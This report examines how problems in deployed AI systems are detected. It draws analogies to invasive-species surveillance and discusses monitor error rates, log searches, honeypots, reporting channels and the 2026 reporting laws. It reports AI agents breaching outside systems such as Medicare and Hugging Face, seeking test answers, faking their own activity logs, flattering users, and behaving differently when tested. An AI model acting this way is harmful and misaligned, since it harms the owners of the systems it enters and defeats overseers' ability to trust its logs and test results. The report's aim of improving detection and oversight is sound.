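OpenAI recorded the breach about eight weeks after it happened, and took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. The agency confirmed the problem only a few days after reading the email, and the government told the public on 24 September. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was deeply disappointed by the company's delay. He also said that investigators would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

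An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the breach came to light after that attack. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that OpenAI began its review partly because of the attack. Without it, the company might never have found the breach. Similarly, residents came forward with older sightings of the whitefly after French officials publicised it.

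If a monitoring program wrongly flagged one run in a million, a review of two billion runs would produce 2,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one. This checking may account for some of the time before August, but it does not explain the four weeks between OpenAI's record and its email.

OpenAI also used what it learned from the Hugging Face attack to make its monitoring more sensitive to the kinds of behaviour involved. This is a sensible way to find similar cases, but it is of little help in finding different ones.

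### Test incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so up to four months may have passed between the first breach and the announcement. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed a real intrusion by a model under test in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Jose and Thomas say Google has also disclosed agents accessing external systems, but they don't give a date or say who noticed first.

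These disclosures came close together, but the breaches may have been further apart. The publicity around Hugging Face could have prompted the other companies to search their records, which would mean a long detection lag, or to publish incidents they already knew about, which they might have detected quickly. The disclosure dates alone are not enough to tell which happened.

### Counting the first reporters

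Four of the five cases have a reasonably clear first reporter, and outsiders made between one and three of those four finds, depending on what counts as noticing. Outsiders first noticed the faults in Claude, and OpenAI first noticed the Medicare breach. Credit for noticing the problem with the GPT-4o update could go to users, who complained after its release, or to the testers who had doubts before it. Credit in the Hugging Face case could go to the company that detected the attack, or to the OpenAI team that saw agents misbehaving in late May. The American count of plant pests had a similarly wide range because the records often did not identify the finder.

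Classifying the two doubtful cases would not help much. Even if the four cases were a random sample and outsiders had found three of them, the true share found by outsiders could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The sample is also not random, because these cases became public only after they affected many customers, a well-known company or a government, and someone chose to disclose them. A fault that annoyed a few hundred people, or an agent that visited a small firm's server, would probably not be on the list. The list also omits problems that nobody found, so, like the counts of pests, it does not measure sensitivity.

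The four cases are not independent, because the attack on Hugging Face led to the review that found the Medicare breach. On 28 July, OpenAI also said that agents had accessed four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it would continue notifying the owners of affected services. Counting each of these as a separate find by the developer would make developers look much better at detection, even though one outside find started the search.

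Released models have many users, and users noticed both of the faults in released products. A model under test has no customers, so only the developer's staff or the owner of an affected computer can notice a problem. Hugging Face had the monitoring and specialists to detect an intrusion, but the Australian government, with far more resources, did not detect one on its statistics site. A small organisation would probably have to wait for the developer to tell it about an intrusion.

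Public collections of AI incidents contain many more cases, but they have a similar bias. The AI Incident Database and the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) draw heavily on news reports, so they tend to include problems that journalists covered. News reports usually identify the person or organisation that announced a problem, which may not have been the first to notice it. Sorting the entries by reporter would therefore leave it uncertain who noticed each problem first. The Hugging Face case had the same uncertainty, because press coverage began with the victim's announcement and the earlier signs became public six weeks later.

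People with access to the developer's logs would produce better records. METR has called for independent investigations of misbehaviour by agents, into which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether training had encouraged the behaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. If investigators also recorded the first alert or staff report, including any the company had dismissed, later counts could separate problems nobody saw from those someone saw but did not recognise.

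## What early detection of problems in deployed AI systems would need

Each of the main ways of finding a new species has a counterpart for deployed AI systems. Developers use some of these counterparts every day, but others exist only in part.

| In biology | For deployed AI | In use in late 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baited traps | Automatic monitors for known harms | Developers run them on their own services | A common way to measure how much they miss |
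| Environmental DNA | Searches of usage logs for unfamiliar activity | Developers search their own logs, sometimes only after an incident | Outside checks on what the searches cover |
| Sentinel trees and hives | Decoy systems that record hostile AI agents | Security teams set decoys for intruders in general | A shared network that warns likely targets |
| Public reports | Routes for users, researchers and affected third parties | Official portals in the EU and California | A duty on state officials to read public reports, and protection for outside researchers |

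### Monitors and false alarms

A monitor scores each conversation or agent run and raises an alarm if the score passes a set level. Its designers choose which harms it should detect, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, so like a baited trap it is of little use for finding anything else. Nearly all the traffic is harmless, so, as with a test for a rare species, most alarms are false even when the false positive rate is very low.

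Suppose a service handles 100 million interactions a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 90 of the harmful ones and about 100,000 of the others, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be true. At three minutes per alarm, checking a day's alarms would take about 5,000 hours, or more than 600 people working eight-hour shifts.

The operator therefore needs a second check, such as a slower and more expensive model that reads only the flagged interactions. If it recognises 90% of the harmful ones, 81 of the original 100 reach a human reviewer. The reviewers' workload then depends on how many false alarms the second check lets through:

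| False alarms let through | False alarms left per day | Share of remaining alarms that are true | Human checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 1.6% | 254 hours |
| 1% | 1,000 | 7.5% | 54 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 45% | 9 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 89% | 5 hours |

For half of the remaining alarms to be true, the second check must clear about 99.92% of the false ones. This is difficult because the false alarms are the harmless interactions that look most like harmful ones, such as a novelist's poisoning scene or a security engineer's test of her own network. A model that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic might wrongly flag 5% of these. The second check would do better with evidence the monitor had not used, such as whether an agent's commands reached an outside server.

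Counting alarms by account also helps. Suppose that the 100 million interactions come from 10 million accounts with ten each, and that ten of those accounts produce all 100 harmful ones. If the operator reviews only accounts with at least three alarms in a day, it will almost certainly catch all ten, and chance alone will add about one innocent account. But false alarms are not random, because some innocent users do work that repeatedly sets off the monitor. If one innocent user in 10,000 does such work, the operator will also have 1,000 innocent accounts to review.

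### Measuring what a monitor misses

An operator can estimate the share of alarms that are false by checking a sample of them. Misses are much harder to measure. The monitor in the example misses ten harmful interactions a day among almost 100 million that it did not flag. Staff would have to read about 26 million of those for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The practical alternative is to plant known harmful interactions in the system and count how many raise an alarm. If the operator plants 59 cases and the monitor flags them all, the operator can be 95% confident that it would flag at least 95% of similar ones. A test built from last year's incidents measures only how well the monitor detects incidents like those. People who misuse a model change their methods when one stops working, so the operator has to repeat the test with new cases.

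The planted cases should test the whole process, including how staff respond. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June 2026, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. If a monitor flags 90% of cases, a second check passes on 90% of those, and staff recognise the importance of half the cases that reach them, the overall sensitivity is about 40%. The National Law Review's compliance guide *New York RAISE Act* suggests simulating an incident to test whether staff recognise it and reach the people who can act.

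Developers have an interest in easy test cases, so it would be better for outsiders to write them. But outside auditors also depend on developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A panel advising the state's governor has suggested that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own.

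### Searching usage logs

Log searches can find problems that nobody designed a monitor for. An analyst, or a model run by one, groups conversations or agent runs by what happened in them and looks for groups that are new, growing or out of place. This is more like metabarcoding than a test for one species. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its past runs, although the attack on Hugging Face had already given it an idea of what to look for.

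A log can record everything that happened, whereas a water sample contains only a tiny part of a river. Suppose AI agents make a million runs a day, and 20 of those runs contact servers they have no reason to contact. A random sample of 10,000 runs has only an 18% chance of including any of the 20. By searching every run, the operator can count these runs and check whether they contacted the same servers. The operator can also search the logs months later.

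This works only if the operator still has accurate records. About eight weeks passed between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's record of it, so a developer that deleted agent logs after 30 days would have found nothing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A separate system that the agents cannot alter should therefore write the logs.

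In late August 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them were about how developers monitor models after release. The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers.

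### Decoys for hostile agents

A decoy, or *honeypot*, is a server, account or file that no legitimate user has any reason to access. Security teams have long used decoys to record human intruders, and can record AI agents the same way. Inside a private network, almost every visit to a decoy deserves investigation, so decoys raise far fewer false alarms than monitors do. On the open internet, ordinary scanning programs also visit decoys, but the operator can look for signs that a visitor is an AI agent, such as replying faster than a person could type or obeying an instruction hidden where a human reader would not see it.

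A decoy, like a sentinel tree, works only if the intruder chooses it. If an agent tries 50 of an organisation's 1,000 systems at random and ten of them are decoys, it has about a 40% chance of touching at least one, but an agent that goes straight to its target will touch none. Good bait improves the odds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, so a file that seemed to contain answers would have been a natural lure inside OpenAI's test environment. But a capable agent might recognise the bait and leave it alone.

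Decoys would be more useful if their owners shared the recordings, because an agent that visits one company's decoy may attack another company next. The reporting provisions in California and New York do not require anyone to run decoys or require officials to warn likely targets.

### Reports from users, researchers and victims

Users first noticed the faults in Claude, and Hugging Face first detected the attack on its own systems. Users, organizations whose systems are attacked, and outside researchers each need a different way to report problems. Users need a simple way to complain inside the product, and the developer needs staff who compare complaints with recent changes. Researchers need permission to look for flaws. The owner of a server that an agent has entered may not know which developer to contact.

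Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the EU's three official routes for reporting violations. Anyone can use the complaints tool, but they must identify themselves and cannot use it to report breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on such a model can report those breaches through a separate channel. The whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer. An ordinary user or independent researcher who suspects that the developer of a general-purpose model has broken its duties therefore seems to have no official way to report it.

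California's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal where developers and the public can report incidents confidentially (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). New York will accept public reports from January 2027. Officials in both states must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. If only 2% of public reports were confirmed, as with calls to New Zealand's pest hotline, officials would read about 50 for each real incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the sorting of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages risks for years.

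People who report problems also need protection. California's law protects employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, if they report certain risks or violations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The governor's panel has recommended adding contractors and former employees.

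Independent researchers can break a developer's terms of use by testing its model for flaws, so those who report one may lose an account or face a legal threat. Many software companies address this by publishing a contact address, promising not to pursue people who test in good faith, and agreeing with the finder when to publish. A scheme for AI would also need someone to pass flaws on to other developers, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others. An expert report for California recommended reporting channels for a model's effects after release, according to Government Technology. The state portals are narrower because they are for critical safety incidents, not flaws that have yet to cause one.

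### Reporting laws in December 2026

The EU, California and New York have each named a body to receive developers' reports. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes the EU's reporting duty, Counsel Stack reprints California's provision, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains New York's.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
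| Who receives reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office, DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline in Euractiv's account | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |

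Illinois will have similar rules from the start of 2027 and will add outside audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In the EU, separate rules for high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The state laws cover only the most serious cases. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes a similar definition in New York.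 At a hearing in August 2026, a Californian official said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". Under a plant health law built this way, nobody would have to report a new beetle until trees had died.

The European reporting threshold is less clear. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes OpenAI reporting more than the law may have required. In the RubyGems incident, however, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Informal contact had also worked in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned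 of them, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

California's and New York's deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so they do not shorten the detection lag. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, the deadline would have been 27 August at the latest in California and 15 August at the latest in New York. A government would have learned of the breach sooner under either law, but the eight weeks before 12 August would have been the same. Both laws also require developers to report to the state, not to the owner of the affected computer.

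Counting a reporting deadline from discovery gives developers a reason not to look for problems, because a company that finds none has nothing to report. Requiring developers to show that their monitoring meets a stated sensitivity, as the EU requires of territories that claim to be free of the fox tapeworm, would remove much of the advantage of not looking. The reporting provisions in California and New York include no such requirement for AI monitors, although New York's largest developers must submit regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, as California's already do.

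Confidentiality limits what others can learn from the reports. Both states exempt them from public records law. California will publish a yearly anonymised summary instead of individual reports from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about unfixed flaws, but publicity can uncover older cases, as it did with the French whitefly. A prompt warning that described the kind of failure, without the details an attacker would need, could help developers find older cases in their own systems.

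In November 2026 the Californian panel recommended a 48-hour deadline and wider reporting of incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly. In New York, the RAISE Act 2.0 bill would add daily fines and yearly outside audits, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the existing rules.

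### Deciding beforehand when to act

Even with a duty to report problems, a developer needs a rule for when to stop a test or withdraw a model. As with eDNA results, the people responsible need to agree on this rule before an alarm arrives. If stopping causes a loss *C*, and failing to stop a real problem causes a loss *L*, stopping is worthwhile when the probability that the problem is real exceeds *C*/*L*.

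Suppose that pausing a test costs $200,000 in lost time and that leaving escaped agents running would cost $20 million on average. The developer should pause if there is more than a 1% chance that the alarm is true. Even an alarm that passes the second check that lets through 5% of false alarms would justify a pause, since 1.6% of such alarms are true. Suspending a customer's account needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake would harm an innocent person.

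A written rule could require staff to pause any test in which an agent contacts a server outside the test, and name the person who can restart it. With such a rule, OpenAI's on-call staff would not have had to judge the June alert by themselves. The rule would also cause some unnecessary pauses, and a developer in a hurry may be tempted to stop counting these cases as alarms.

Governments also need agreed thresholds. The Californian panel would let the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and would require developers to show that they can shut their models down. Without agreed thresholds, officials would have to decide during the emergency what counts as dangerous, with less information than the company has.

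### Where the comparison fails

Developers have some advantages over biologists. They can search complete records, and they can almost immediately withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, whereas campaigns to eradicate a species often fail. OpenAI began restoring the earlier GPT-4o four days after it started releasing an update that made the model flatter users. But withdrawing a model does not recover data that an agent has copied or undo the effects of advice that a user has followed.

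These advantages disappear when a developer releases a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy the model, alter it and run it privately. The developer has no logs of that use and cannot recall the copies, so monitors and log searches are useful only before release or on services that still host the model. Detecting problems in private copies depends on decoys and on reports from victims, who may not be able to tell which model was involved. Thorough testing before release therefore matters more for open weights than for hosted models, much as border inspection matters more for a pest that nobody can eradicate.

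Harm from AI can also spread much faster than a beetle. If an operator reviews agent logs once a day and has a 50% chance of recognising a problem each time, the formula for sentinel hives gives an average delay of 36 hours. Hourly reviews would cut the delay to 90 minutes. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, so even a report within 72 hours of discovery could have arrived after it ended. Reporting laws can help other companies prepare, but containing an attack requires automatic limits and staff who can respond at night and at weekends.

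New faults also don't have to spread from one place. An invasive species starts in a small area, while a software update can reach every user within a day. Developers can confine a new fault to a small group at first by releasing an update to 1% of users and watching them closely. This limits the damage but also makes complaints a weaker signal, as happened with the first fault in Claude because of its small scale.

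A model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Surveys of invasive species have less of this problem, although rats can be wary of traps. If a model recognises tests, good results before release are weak evidence about its behaviour afterwards, and a decoy that looks artificial may detect nothing. Planted cases avoid part of this problem because they test the monitor with recorded behaviour, but the recordings still have to resemble what the model does when nobody is testing it.

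### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and other people's secrets. The monitor in the example flags about 36 million harmless interactions a year, and staff who read every flagged interaction would read more than 1,000 harmless ones for each harmful one. If a company keeps logs to find misuse, a court may also order it to hand them over, a hacker may steal them, or the company may later use them for something else.

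Automation partly addresses this objection. If a second automated check lets through only 0.1% of the false alarms, people read about 100 innocent interactions a day instead of 100,000. Software still reads all of them, and some users will reasonably object to that even if no person ever reads theirs. Users may also avoid asking about sensitive subjects, a harm that false alarm counts don't measure.

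Analysts can also work with summaries that omit identifying details and look only at patterns shared by many users. This protects individuals but hides rare events. If the system showed only groups of at least 1,000 users, a new form of misuse by 20 people would not appear. Lowering the minimum would reveal it sooner but would also make it easier to identify individual users.

Short retention periods protect users, but they also remove evidence. An operator could delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep records of what agents did on other people's computers for longer. It could also ask users who complain for permission to read the conversation. An easier way to share conversations might have shortened the investigation into the faults in Claude.

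The privacy objection is weakest for a developer's own tests, because their logs usually contain no customers' conversations. A company can record every command in these tests and keep the records for years with little effect on anyone's privacy. All the intrusions in the previous section's table involved systems in such tests.
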